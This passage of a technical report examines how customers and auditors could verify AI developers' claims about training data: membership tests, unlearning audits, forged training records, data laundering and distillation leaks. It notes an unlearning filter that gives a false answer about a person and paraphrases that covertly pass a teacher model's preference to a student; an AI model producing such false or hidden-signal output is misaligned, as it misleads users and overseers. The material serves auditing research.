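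A low score is just as hard to interpret. British and American government institutes found that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading US models at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that the gap might be due to distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. That is possible, but K3's successor scored much higher, which suggests that K3's base model could have done far better with different later training.

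### Whether a claim about a collection is enough

Defenders of these tests can reply that a contract claim rarely depends on identifying the exact document used. If a provider promised not to train on any of a customer's files, evidence that it used some of them shows a breach. Evidence that it used at least one of a group of near-copies, such as successive drafts of a confidential report, is also enough if the promise covers every version, as it might for such drafts, and none was public.

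Collections are easier to test. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, 13 pairs of documents gave an 80 percent chance of detecting that the developer had used the collection, with a false positive rate of 5 percent. The tests work best when the developer used much of the collection. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on synthetic web articles and tested collections of 30 to 100 documents at the same false positive rate. They detected at least 96.7 percent of the collections when half of the documents were in the training data, but only 9 to 26 percent when a tenth of them were.

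A larger collection doesn't correct an unfair comparison. When Banaei and colleagues added research papers to a model's training data, the model also improved on similar papers it had never seen. Its average loss on those unused papers was 0.042 lower than that of a twin model trained without the added papers, while training on a particular paper lowered the loss on that paper by only about another 0.023. They then compared 13 unused research papers with unused posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer website. In more than 99.9 percent of trials, the test wrongly indicated that the developer had trained on the papers. A law firm could make the same mistake if it compared its contracts with ordinary business letters, because the developer may have trained on thousands of public contracts.

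Niu and colleagues proved guarantees that depend on a fair set of comparison documents. They suggest using texts published after the model's release, which is the first substitute that Zhang and colleagues reject. Niu and colleagues leave correcting for changes over time to future research. Their proof therefore doesn't resolve the objection that an outsider can't show that the comparison is fair, which still seems decisive for published text.

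The defenders have a better case when a developer fine-tunes a publicly available model on a customer's files. The auditor can then use the model from before fine-tuning as a reference, as *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) recommends. The method compares the probabilities that the two models gave to each word that the fine-tuned model's top prediction got wrong, and it doesn't require training any reference models. But when Liu and colleagues tested it with the false positive rate set to 5 percent, it wrongly flagged 63 percent of unused stories that had near-copies in the training data.

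### What would settle the matter

A developer could supply the missing comparison by repeating part of its training without the customer's files. Banaei and colleagues found that the test needed 13 pairs of documents when the repeated run otherwise matched the original, and 14 when it used the data in a different order. With only the checkpoint from before that stage of training, the test needed 87 pairs. But an auditor would have to trust the developer to leave the files out of the repeated run, and a developer that allowed this much access could probably let the auditor search the training data directly.

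Customers could also create a fair comparison themselves, without adding any marks to their documents. Before using a chatbot, a company could sort similar documents into pairs and flip a coin to decide which one of each pair to upload. It would keep the other private. If the provider didn't train on the uploads, each uploaded document would have an even chance of scoring higher than its partner. With 20 pairs, the probability that 17 or more of the uploaded documents score higher is

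(1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.13%.

The numbers in the brackets count the ways of getting exactly 17, 18, 19 and 20 higher scores. The two documents in a pair don't have to be equally difficult, because the coin is equally likely to pick either one. The method also avoids the Harry Potter problem as long as both documents stay confidential. The company would need records of the coin flips that a court could trust, and it would have to do without the chatbot for half of these documents. Like a canary, this method can't help with files that the company has already sent.

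The auditor would also have to choose the test and the threshold in advance. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) warns that choosing among several tests afterwards raises the error rate. If an auditor runs ten independent tests, each with a false positive rate of 1 percent, and reports the most incriminating result, the chance of a false accusation is about 10 percent.

The same paper points out that nobody knows how sensitive a test is until they have tried it on cases with known answers. The largest model in the experiments described here had 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models. The tests might work better on larger models, since Hayes and colleagues found that detection improved with model size when the amount of training data was fixed. To find out, a developer would have to insert a random selection of documents into a full-scale training run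 and let auditors try to identify them.

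## Whether the removal of data from a trained model can be verified

A customer may discover that a developer trained a model on its files, or may allow the training and later withdraw permission. Deleting the files leaves their influence in the model's weights. The FTC has sometimes ordered developers to delete the whole model, but that also destroys what the model learned from other people's data. Developers would rather remove only the influence of the disputed files, and the customer then needs a way to check whether they succeeded.

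### Exact and approximate unlearning

In exact unlearning, the developer removes the files from the dataset and retrains the model from random starting weights. The files then have no influence on the new model, unless copies of them remain in the dataset. However, retraining a large model costs about as much as the original training.

Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, describe a version that needs less computation. The developer divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each one, and combines their answers. With 20 equal shards, removing one document means retraining one model, or about 5 percent of the work. But removing 50 randomly scattered documents would mean retraining 18 or 19 models on average, so a developer that expects deletion requests should keep each customer's files in the same shard. The separate models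 also tend to perform worse, because each learns from only a twentieth of the data. For language models, researchers have proposed leaving the main model unchanged and training a separate set of added weights on each shard. The developer can then switch off the affected set and retrain only that one.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead. Common methods include:

- **Gradient ascent.** The developer runs training steps in reverse, so that the model's loss on the files rises.
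- **Fine-tuning on the other data.** The developer keeps training without the files and hopes that the model gradually forgets them.
- **Subtracting saved updates.** During training, the developer records how each file changed the weights, and later subtracts those changes.
- **Hessian-based updates.** The developer uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how the weights would have differed without the files, and moves them by that amount.

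None of these reliably gives the same result as retraining. Subtracting saved updates leaves a trace because every later training step started from weights the files had already changed, as Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues explain in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*. Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, and too much of it ruins the model.

Some researchers also use the term "unlearning" for filters and for instructions not to discuss the files. These methods leave the weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can recover the information immediately, as *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

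### Certified unlearning

Retraining provides a standard for judging the approximate methods. A method is certified if somebody has proved that no test can distinguish its results from retrained models by more than a stated amount. The proof gives two numbers, *ε* and *δ*. Count a hit when a test flags a model that the developer trained on the data and then unlearned, and a false positive when it flags a model retrained without the data. For every possible test,

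hit rate ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> × false positive rate + *δ*.

The inequality must also hold with the two kinds of model swapped. If *ε* and *δ* are both zero, no test can do better than guessing. If *ε* is 1, a test with a false positive rate of 1 percent has a hit rate of at most about 2.7 percent, plus *δ*. Lin and colleagues used the same kind of *ε* to measure how thoroughly a company had removed people's data.

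An auditor can use this inequality to check a developer's claim. Suppose a test gets 50 percent hits at a false positive rate of 1 percent, and *δ* is close to zero. Then

0.5 ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> × 0.01, so *ε* ≥ ln 50 ≈ 3.9.

This refutes a claim that *ε* is 1. In practice, the auditor has to estimate both rates from actual models. Suppose it made 100 models of each kind, and the test flagged 50 of the unlearned ones and one of the retrained ones. Allowing for sampling error would lower the bound to about 2.0. That would still refute the claim, but the auditor would have had to train 200 models.

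An audit of this kind can refute a certificate but can't confirm one, since a better test might always exist. The certificates also cover few commercially important models. Most of the proofs require a convex loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl with no separate low points, as in simple regression. The loss of a neural network doesn't have this shape. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that theorists have mostly studied convex problems with few dimensions, and that whether most unlearning methods can be certified remains poorly understood.

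### Testing the methods on small models

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, built an auditor that calculates a lower bound on *ε*. To test a method on an image classifier, they set aside 4,500 images, a tenth of the training data, and did the following:

1. They picked half of these images at random, trained the classifier on them together with the rest of the data, and then used the method to remove them.
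2. They looked at how confidently the resulting model classified each of the 4,500 images, and guessed which ones it had learned and then unlearned. They could abstain on a third of the images.
3. They repeated this with new random halves and calculated the smallest *ε* that could explain how often they guessed correctly.

If the method removed the images perfectly, the resulting model would carry no information about which half they had picked, and they would guess correctly about half the time. They used 50 runs of training and unlearning to learn what each case looks like, and ten more to test the method. They also tested the uncertified methods on a small model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays. These are some of the lower bounds:

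| Method | Images | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Model clipping (certified) | About 0 | Not tested |
| Gradient ascent | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning on the other data | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 4.18 |

Model clipping limits the size of the weights and adds random noise to them before fine-tuning on the remaining data. Another certified method, rewind-to-delete, also got very low bounds. The uncertified methods did badly on the images. An *ε* of 10 allows a test's hit rate to be 22,000 times its false positive rate, so an *ε* of 80 offers effectively no protection. The bounds can get this high because the auditor guesses about thousands of images at once and is very unlikely to get most of them right by luck.

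The Hessian-based method had the highest bound, even though its inventors had proved that it works. Their proof assumes a convex loss, but the image classifier was a neural network, whose loss is not convex. A developer could cite this proof in good faith to a customer who cannot tell that the assumption fails.

Gradient ascent left almost no detectable trace on Shakespeare but an obvious one on images, so a good result on one kind of data is weak evidence about another. Results also depend on which data is removed. The bound for the Hessian-based method fell from 142.5 to 10 when the images to be removed came mostly from different categories than the rest.

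Passing this audit proves much less than failing it. Sarmasarkar and colleagues ran model clipping with settings that certify only an *ε* of 100,000, which is no guarantee in practice, and the audit's lower bound on *ε* was still about zero. The method may work much better than the certified *ε* implies, or the audit may be too weak to detect what remains. On a simple one-dimensional convex problem, where a tighter audit is possible, the best lower bound was 0.39 for a certified *ε* of 1 and 2.5 for a certified *ε* of 10.

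The audit also tests the unlearning method rather than a particular deletion. The auditor has to repeat the training and unlearning dozens of times, which is practical for a small image classifier but not for a commercial language model. A customer could ask for evidence that the developer's method passed on small models, but would still have to trust that it works as well on the large one and that the developer actually used it.

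### Eleven methods for language models

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, compared eleven unlearning methods on language models with up to eight billion weights. In the main test, they trained the models on questions and answers about fictitious authors and then tried to remove some of the authors. They judged each method on four requirements:

- **Forgetting.** The model no longer gives the facts it was supposed to forget.
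- **Retained ability.** It still answers questions about the other authors.
- **Leakage.** An outsider who reads its answers can't tell which authors the developer removed.
- **Evidence.** The developer can show that the model changed on the requested data and not on the rest.

None of the eleven methods met all four requirements. Four methods missed only one. Three of these damaged the model's other knowledge, and the fourth leaked information because it trains the model to give answers such as "I'm not sure I can answer that", from which an outsider can tell that there was something to remove. A model treated with a different method still answered a question about one author's books exactly as it had before.

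For the fourth requirement, Tiwary and colleagues calculate how much less likely an answer has become:

gap = average over the words of [log *p*(word | original model) − log *p*(word | unlearned model)].

If the original model gave each word of an answer a probability of 0.5 and the unlearned model gives each word 0.005, the gap is ln 100, or about 4.6. The developer calculates the gap for the data it was asked to remove and for the data it kept. On this definition, it has good evidence of removal if the gap is almost always larger for the removed data.

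This evidence requires trusting the developer, because calculating the gap takes both the original and the unlearned model, and normally only the developer has them. Even an honestly calculated gap shows only that the model has become less likely to produce the text. A developer can cause that by training the model to avoid the text, without removing what the model learned from it.

Tiwary and colleagues' own solution illustrates the problem. They first train the unlearned model until the gap for the removed data is about 6, which means it gives the words roughly a 400th of their original probability. But they still use the original model, which contains the data, to draft each answer to users, and the system rejects the draft if the gap is too large. This greatly improved the average scores for evidence and leakage in the main test. But a developer whose contract requires deletion would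 breach it every time it used the original model.

The replacement answers can also be false. When asked whether a fictitious geologist held a teaching position, the original model correctly named her university, while the filtered system answered that she wasn't tied to any educational institution. A false answer like this about a real person could be worse than the original answer.

Tiwary and colleagues also point out that even retraining from scratch doesn't prove to an outsider that the data is gone. After an honest retraining, the customer can see only that the new model shows no sign of the customer's files. A model that has merely learned not to output them may look the same. Seeing the new weights wouldn't settle the question either, so the customer would need evidence about how the developer produced the model.

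A customer that planted a canary in its files before sending them can more easily catch a failed deletion. If a test still detects the canary, the developer hasn't removed the files. If the test doesn't detect it, the developer may have retrained the model, or may have found and suppressed only the canary. Without a canary, near-copies of the files elsewhere in the training data can make a successful deletion look like a failed one.

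### When removed knowledge comes back

Many approximate methods appear to suppress knowledge without removing it. Tiwary and colleagues cite studies in which researchers recovered "forgotten" facts by using specially written prompts, translating the question, or training the model a little more on unrelated text. This is a practical problem for deletion promises because developers often keep training their models after release, and many let customers fine-tune them. A fact that was hard to extract during an audit might be easy to extract a month later.

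*Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) used several methods to draw out knowledge from unlearned models and found that a notable amount remained. The effect was much smaller on a benchmark of fictitious authors, which Tiwary and colleagues used for their main test. The paper suggests this is because the exact questions and answers are available during unlearning. Facts about real people appear in training data in many forms, and a developer may not find them all. Results for fictitious authors may therefore make unlearning look more successful than it would be for a real customer's data.

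The usual checks can also miss text that is still easy to extract. In an experiment described in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026), researchers taught a model a secret that it revealed in response to one particular prompt. They then ran a standard unlearning method until a common check for verbatim memorisation indicated that the model had forgotten the content. The model still revealed the secret every time it received the prompt. The researchers also constructed the opposite case, text that every membership test flagged but that their attacks couldn't extract. None of the audits they evaluated was sufficient on its own.

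An auditor with access to the weights could test for suppressed knowledge by fine-tuning a copy of the model and checking whether the deleted text returns. The fine-tuning data must not contain the text or the facts in it, because any model could learn them from that data. The auditor also needs a similar model that never had the data, to see how much of the text fine-tuning would produce anyway, but getting one means paying for the retraining that the developer was trying to avoid.

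A dishonest developer can make these checks even less reliable. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) showed with image classifiers that a model's outputs can make it appear to have unlearned data even though the weights that hold the knowledge haven't changed.

### What an audit reveals about other people's data

A thorough audit can also expose data that nobody asked the developer to delete. Tang and colleagues prove this for convex models when the auditor can only send queries and read the probabilities the model returns.

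Training on the deleted data shifted the model's weights in some direction, and training on any similar record that the developer kept shifted them in a similar direction. A query sensitive enough to detect what remains of the deleted data will therefore also respond to the kept record. An auditor could design queries that avoid this only if it already knew the kept records.

Let *α* be the chance that the audit passes a developer who did only part of the required unlearning, and *α*′ the chance that it fails an honest one. Let *β* be the auditor's advantage in guessing whether a particular record is still in the training data, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means certainty. For a large dataset and a fixed number of queries, the result is approximately

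*β* ≥ min(*κ*, 1) × (1 − *α* − *α*′).

*κ* depends mainly on how similarly the record and the deleted data affect the model. It also rises as the cheating becomes subtler, because the auditor needs more sensitive queries to detect it. *κ* was close to zero for most records, but for the most exposed ones it was at least about 0.2 when the deleted data made up no more than a tenth of the total. If both error rates are 5 percent, *β* is at least 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for these records, so the auditor could tell whether such a record was in the training data about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

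That leak is modest, but the leaks in the experiments were larger than the minimum. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, though Tang and colleagues found the same tension when they tested 32 image classifiers and 128 small networks trained on shopping records.

Tiwary and colleagues note that someone who can query a model both before and after unlearning can sometimes reconstruct the deleted text from differences in the outputs. A developer therefore has a legitimate reason not to let every customer run unlimited tests, although refusing would also help a dishonest developer avoid scrutiny. An independent auditor bound by confidentiality could run the tests for all customers, but they would have to trust the auditor with whatever it learned.

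### Proving that the developer followed the procedure

Because different datasets can produce the same model, *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the only auditable claim a developer can make about unlearning is that it used a particular algorithm. Several groups have since designed cryptographic proofs of that claim.

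In Eisenhofer and colleagues' system, the process works as follows:

1. The developer publishes commitments to its training data and its model, and proves that training on the data produced the model.
2. When a customer asks for a record to be deleted, the developer takes it out of the dataset, updates the model with the agreed method, and proves that it did both correctly.
3. The developer adds a hash of the record to a list of deletions. It can't take anything off this list, and it proves that no record on the list is still in the training data.
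4. It gives a new proof each time it changes the model, so that it can't quietly put the record back.

The proof of the original training in step 1 is necessary because a dishonest developer could otherwise start from a model trained on different data. The last step requires the customer, or an auditor acting for it, to check every later update.

Eisenhofer and colleagues tested the system on very small models, each trained with three passes over 100 records of ten numbers. In the deletion tests, they removed ten of the records:

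| What the developer proves | Time to produce the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a linear regression | 4 min 32 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Deletion from it by retraining | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Deletion by subtracting saved updates | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
| Deletion by gradient ascent | 53 s | 20 s |
| Training a neural network with four hidden neurons | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

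One proof of training took nearly five seconds per training step for a neural network with only about 50 weights. Newer proofs can handle far larger models, but retraining a commercial language model from scratch under such a proof is still not feasible.

The faster proofs in the table establish less. Only the proof of retraining shows that the data was removed. A proof that the developer ran gradient ascent correctly doesn't show that the data is gone, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues' results suggest that gradient ascent often fails to remove it.

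*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses zero-knowledge proofs to prove exact retraining. The developer commits to its data and a table of ones and zeros. Each bit includes or excludes one piece of data throughout training, so the developer can remove a record by changing its bit and retraining, without changing the rest of the dataset. The proof doesn't reveal which records the developer removed, or how many. The bits can also exclude part of a record, such as the pixels that show a face in a photograph. One retraining can cover requests from many customers, which reduces the computation per request.

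Wang and colleagues also consider a developer that chooses training batches to imitate the effect of the deleted data. In their system, a random process that anyone can check picks the batches. This doesn't help if the dataset contains a duplicate of the deleted record, since the duplicate has the same effect on the model. They therefore add a proof that compares each remaining record's effect with that of the deleted record and flags records whose effects are too similar. Somebody still has to decide what to do with the flagged records, which may belong to other customers who want to keep them in the dataset.

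If the customer trusts the hardware, the developer could instead retrain the model inside a trusted execution environment, which would be much faster than producing these proofs.

A proof of retraining shows that a clean model exists, but not that the developer destroyed the old one, whose weights may still be on a disk. Eisenhofer and colleagues treat secure erasure as a separate and difficult problem. In practice, a contract has to rely on a sworn statement that the old model was destroyed, as the FTC did with Everalbum.

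Deletion takes the least work to verify when the developer plans for it before training. If a developer fine-tunes a separate set of added weights on each customer's files, it can honour a deletion request by discarding that set, without changing any other customer's model. A proof or an attestation then has to cover only a short fine-tuning run instead of the training of the whole model. The developer would still have to show that the files had not gone into the main model or anyone else's added weights. It also can't use this method for files already mixed into a general training set.

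## Whether a training record can be false or incomplete

A customer who can't settle a dispute by testing the model needs the developer's record of how it trained the model. That record may be false, or it may be accurate but leave out how the customer's files influenced the model.

### Different batches, nearly the same step

In each training step, the developer changes the weights according to the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have the same average. In a model with a single weight, two documents with gradients of 3 and 5 have an average of 4, and so do two documents with gradients of 1 and 7, so nobody can tell from the new weight which pair the developer used. A real model has millions or billions of weights, and it is far harder for two batches to have the same average for all of them. But if an auditor allows for rounding differences, the averages only have to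 be nearly the same.

Thudi and colleagues apply this to the definition of unlearning. Many researchers had considered an item unlearned if training without it could have produced the same weights. If another batch, without the disputed item, gives nearly the same training step, the original model already meets that definition, and the developer can claim to have removed the item without changing anything.

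A saved training record offers less protection against a dishonest developer than against a thief. Proof of learning was a defence against model thieves, who would have to invent a whole training history. A dishonest developer already has the real history and needs to change only the steps that included the disputed item.

Thudi and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance above zero, a developer with unlimited data and a free choice of batch size can assemble a dataset whose training record also fits entirely different data. When they tested this on a small classifier of handwritten digits, using batches of 1,000 images, the substitute data produced weights only about 10<sup>−6</sup> away from the recorded ones.

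They therefore conclude that an auditor can check only the procedure, which the developer must design to be open to outside scrutiny. Even proof that every calculation was correct wouldn't be enough, because a developer could correctly calculate a step on the substitute batch. The auditor would also need some control over where the data came from.

### How close a forgery has to come

The argument depends on how much numerical error an auditor tolerates, and Baluta and colleagues, in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), would allow none. Repeating a step with the same random seeds, software and hardware should give exactly the same numbers, so they treat any difference as a sign of cheating. They found conditions that an auditor can check at a particular checkpoint. If the conditions hold, they prove that no other set of samples gives exactly the same step. The conditions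 held at every checkpoint the researchers sampled, including some that the earlier method had classed as forgeable. The researchers also found that small errors grow during training until the final models are clearly different. In a talk of the same title, Baluta presented the test as a way for courts to resolve disputes over copyrighted training data.

An auditor often won't have the original hardware, though. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, therefore measured how much honest repetitions differ and compared this with the errors of known forgeries. They used four small models:

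- a network with 1,601 weights, trained on tabular data
- a classifier of handwritten digits with 61,706 weights
- a transformer (the design behind most language models) with 657,758 weights, trained on film reviews
- an image classifier with 5.7 million weights.

They repeated the recorded steps ten times and measured the largest distance between the new weights and the recorded ones. With ordinary 32-bit numbers on the same type of GPU, this distance was never more than about 10<sup>−6</sup>. Model size and batch size made little difference. Moving from one type of GPU to another increased the distance about tenfold for the digit classifier, and less precise 16-bit formats increased it up to a thousandfold.

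Forgeries that replaced a whole batch produced errors at least 10,000 times the largest difference found in honest records, both with 32-bit numbers and with one of the 16-bit formats. With bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format that is common in AI training, the ratio was still about 100. A careful auditor would notice errors of either size.

Replacing a single item is easier, because the rest of the batch stays the same. The error then ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the honest difference, but with bfloat16 and batches of 100, it was sometimes no larger than that difference. Items the model already predicted well were the easiest to replace, since their gradients are small and hardly affect the average.

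Choosing the tolerance is also difficult. Suliman and colleagues describe an auditor who measures differences of 10<sup>−8</sup> on one type of GPU and sets the limit there. An honest developer's results on another type could differ by 10<sup>−6</sup> and fail the audit, but a looser limit would give forgers more room. When Suliman and colleagues switched off the software feature that picks the fastest way to do each calculation, repetitions on the same type of GPU matched exactly, but repetitions on different types still differed. Srivastava and colleagues' rounding logs solve this problem, though so far only for small models.

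### Why a batch of one is safe

Suliman and colleagues also prove that forgery is impossible if each batch contains one example and the network is fully connected, meaning that every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The proof covers classification tasks in which each example belongs to exactly one category.

A network with a single layer shows why. Let *x<sub>i</sub>* be one of the inputs, such as a pixel, and *p<sub>c</sub>* the probability that the model gives to category *c*. Let *y<sub>c</sub>* be 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others. Each category has a constant that the model adds to its score, and the gradient for that constant is

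*g<sub>c</sub>* = *p<sub>c</sub>* − *y<sub>c</sub>*.

The gradient for the weight that connects input *i* to category *c* is

*g<sub>ic</sub>* = *x<sub>i</sub>*(*p<sub>c</sub>* − *y<sub>c</sub>*).

The probability is always strictly between 0 and 1, so *g<sub>c</sub>* is never zero, and dividing gives *x<sub>i</sub>* = *g<sub>ic</sub>*/*g<sub>c</sub>*. The correct category is the only one with a negative *g<sub>c</sub>*. The gradient therefore determines the whole example, and no other example can produce it. ∎

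Developers use much larger batches, for which the proof fails. Suliman and colleagues show that infinitely many other batches can then give exactly the same step if the inputs can be any numbers. But the pixels of a real image must be whole numbers from 0 to 255. Nobody knows an efficient method for finding a substitute batch that meets this condition, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that no efficient method exists.

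Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, estimate how rare substitutes are. If *ε* is the tolerance and each item consists of *d* numbers, the volume of the set of items that could replace a given one shrinks at least as fast as

*ε*<sup>(*d* − *r*)/2</sup>,

where *r* roughly counts the directions in which an item can change without much effect on the gradient. In linear regression *r* is 2. With 100 numbers per item, halving the tolerance therefore shrinks this bound by a factor of 2<sup>49</sup>, or about 560 trillion. A forger is very unlikely to come across a substitute by chance and would have to use strange data, which an auditor could look for with statistical tests. However, the estimate assumes data spread smoothly over many possibilities. Real collections are full of near-copies, which give nearly the same gradient and don't look strange at all.

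Together, these results make it implausible that a developer could use the known methods to replace whole batches unnoticed. They are much weaker evidence about replacing a single customer file in a commercial model's training record. Such a file would typically be one item in a large bfloat16 batch, the case in which forgeries came closest. A language model also usually trains on most of its text only once, so the forger needs one good substitute per file instead of one for every pass. Suliman and colleagues' largest model was also thousands of times smaller than a typical commercial one.

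Choi and colleagues' scheme, which derives the random seed from the data, is a better defence. It requires the developer to choose the data first, whereas the forger that Thudi and colleagues describe already knows the weights and looks for data that fit them. Choi and colleagues argue that this would make forging a complete history extremely hard, though they haven't proved it impossible.

### A true record that leaves things out

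Suppose a law firm sends a chatbot provider an archive of five million tokens under a promise that the provider won't train on it. The provider later releases a new model and gives an auditor the record of the training run. The auditor repeats every step, gets exactly the same weights, and finds none of the firm's files among the listed documents. The record is true, but the files could still have influenced the model in several ways:

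| How the files could have influenced the model | What the developer would have to record |
|---|---|
| The run started from weights that an earlier run had trained on the files | Every earlier run, back to random starting weights |
| A separate run trained another copy of the model on the files, and the developer blended the two sets of weights | All training on all the developer's machines, and every later change to the weights |
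| The developer trained on a reworded version of the files | The origin of every document and every program that altered it |
| Another model that had seen the files wrote training text or guided the new model's answers | That model's own training record, and everything it received as input |
| Employees read the files and wrote training examples based on them | Who prepared the data and which files they had opened |

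If the developer reworded the files before training, testing the finished model may not help either. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on Wikipedia articles, and a simple loss test perfectly distinguished those articles from unused ones. When they instead fine-tuned the model on versions that GPT-4o had rewritten in a lyrical style, the test's AUC on the original articles fell to 0.539, barely better than guessing. The best of the five tests they tried reached 0.603.

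Researchers recovered some of the signal by guessing how the developer had rewritten the text. Their method tries 23 kinds of writing, from news to lyrics, keeps the one that best separates the owner's documents from unused ones, and then refines the instructions for rewriting. This strengthened the standard tests on three families of models. But the best of many rewritings will separate two sets of documents slightly even by chance, so an auditor should confirm the result on documents not used in the search.

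### Use through another model

Developers increasingly train models on text or images that other models produced, which can make an accurate description of the data misleading. Adobe promoted its image generator Firefly as "commercially safe" because it had trained the model mainly on its own library of licensed images. Bloomberg's *Adobe's 'Ethical' AI Firefly Used Rivals' AI Images for Training* (2024) reported that some of the training images came from rival AI models. About 5 percent of the images Adobe selected from the library were AI-generated, according to The Decoder, which called Adobe's description technically correct but not fully transparent. A training record that gave Adobe's library as the source of these images would also have been true, but it would not have shown that AI models produced them.

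Generated text can carry traces of the private data a model was trained on. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, fine-tuned a language model with seven billion weights on film reviews or news articles and had it write new ones. They tried to work out, from the new texts alone, which originals had been in the training data. Their AUC was 0.71 for the reviews and 0.66 for the news, which is clearly better than guessing but far too low to support an accusation about a single document.

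Canaries, the strongest test for direct training, also work less well here. A canary had to appear eight times as often in the private data to be as detectable from the generated text as from the model itself. The random strings a model memorises most distinctly are also the ones it is least likely to repeat in an ordinary review. Meeus and colleagues got better results with canaries that begin like normal text and end in something unusual. An owner worried about indirect use should therefore plant some of these canaries as well as random numbers.

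*Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) found that distilling a "teacher" model into a "student" gives the teacher's training data only limited protection. Membership inference could succeed even when nobody had queried the teacher on the private items. *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (2025) found that a student could also pick up private information from synthetic images that looked nothing like the private ones.

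A newer kind of distillation is a particular problem for anyone who relies on a list of training documents. The student model receives a question and writes its own answer. The teacher model receives the same question and a confidential reference answer, and for each word of the student's answer it supplies the probabilities the student should learn to match. If a hospital's notes guided the teacher while the student saw only descriptions of the cases, a list of everything the student read would omit the notes.

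Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, tested whether an auditor can still tell from the student which records the teacher used. They trained five small models on mathematics, medical questions and programming, and tested each of the 15 resulting students on 512 used and 512 unused records. The best existing test for each student had an average AUC of 0.614. Their own test reached 0.875. It looks for words in the student's new answers to which the student assigns a higher probability than any of eight reference models does. However, the auditor needs a lot of information, including the disputed records, the teacher, the training settings and similar data for the reference models.

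Even a person who reads all the generated text may miss what it passes on to a model trained on it. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase unrelated text. Training a student model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. It isn't clear how general this is, because *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes such effects to fine-tuning with LoRA. The experiments also concern preferences, so they don't show that a model would pass on the contents of a law firm's files in this way.

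Whether any of this breaks a contract depends on the wording. It isn't clear, for instance, whether the training ban in Anthropic's commercial terms covers exercises that a model writes for the developer after reading a customer's files. A customer who cares about indirect use should have the contract prohibit training on anything derived from its files.

### Which gaps an auditor can close

A commitment to the data prevents the developer from changing the list later, and cryptography can then show that a file isn't on it. Sun and Zhang, in *PoT*, propose a proof of training that can establish whether the developer included a given item, without revealing the rest of the data. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* combines a proof of the training calculation with a proof of what the dataset contains. It needs about 80 kilobytes per training step for batches of 256 records,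 but the test used a small set of credit card data with at most 23 features per record. The paper also identifies and corrects a flaw in the checking procedure for linear regression, which shows that auditors need to examine the proof systems too. In the law firm's case, such proofs would rule out only exact copies on the list.

If a training record starts from known random weights and covers every step, it rules out earlier training on the files. Many developers build new models on old ones, so they would need an unbroken chain of records back to a random start. An easier check for the law firm is whether the provider published a commitment to the starting weights before the firm sent its archive. If so, those weights can't contain anything learned from the provider's copy. The same is true of a teacher model whose weights were committed before then, although the teacher could still receive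 the files as input.

Hardware accounting can expose a large separate run, but not a brief fine-tuning run on one archive. It is even less useful against a teacher that merely reads the files. Reading takes about two operations per weight per token, so a model with 70 billion weights would need

2 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (5 × 10<sup>6</sup>) = 7 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP

to read the whole archive. The cluster of 10,000 chips in the earlier examples could do this in about a fifth of a second. The provider's model also has to read the files to answer the firm's questions, so the same calculation can be permitted or forbidden depending on what the provider does with the output.

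That leaves reworded files, text from other models and examples written by employees. All of these require a record of where each document came from, a control that Thudi and colleagues considered necessary but left to future research. For a single customer, it may be more practical to log every person and program that opens the archive. This log would be far shorter than the history of a training set with billions of documents, and an auditor could ask what each program did with the text. But it would cover only the copies that the provider admits to having. Wang and colleagues concede that their cryptographic proofs have the same limit, because a developer with direct access to the data can always leak it to someone else.

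## Whether the model that was tested is the model in use, and behaves the same

Training records and test results describe a model at one moment. A customer who relies on them when signing a two-year contract needs to know whether the same model is still in use in the second year and still complies with the contract. The provider could switch to another model that does the job equally well, or keep the same weights and change the model's behaviour with a new hidden instruction.

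### Version pinning

A model's name on a price list often refers to whichever version the provider currently recommends. Many services also offer dated versions, and a customer can pin its software to one of them by naming it in every request. This protects the customer from routine upgrades until the provider retires that version.

However, the customer has pinned only a label, and the provider decides what to run under it. Even if the weights stay the same, the answers can change if the provider alters the filters, the software, the precision of the arithmetic or the hidden instructions that precede each request.

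*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes two reasons for providers to make such changes quietly. A provider can save memory and computation by quantising a model, or storing its weights with fewer digits. When the advertised model is overloaded, the provider can also send requests to a less busy variant, such as one fine-tuned on different data.

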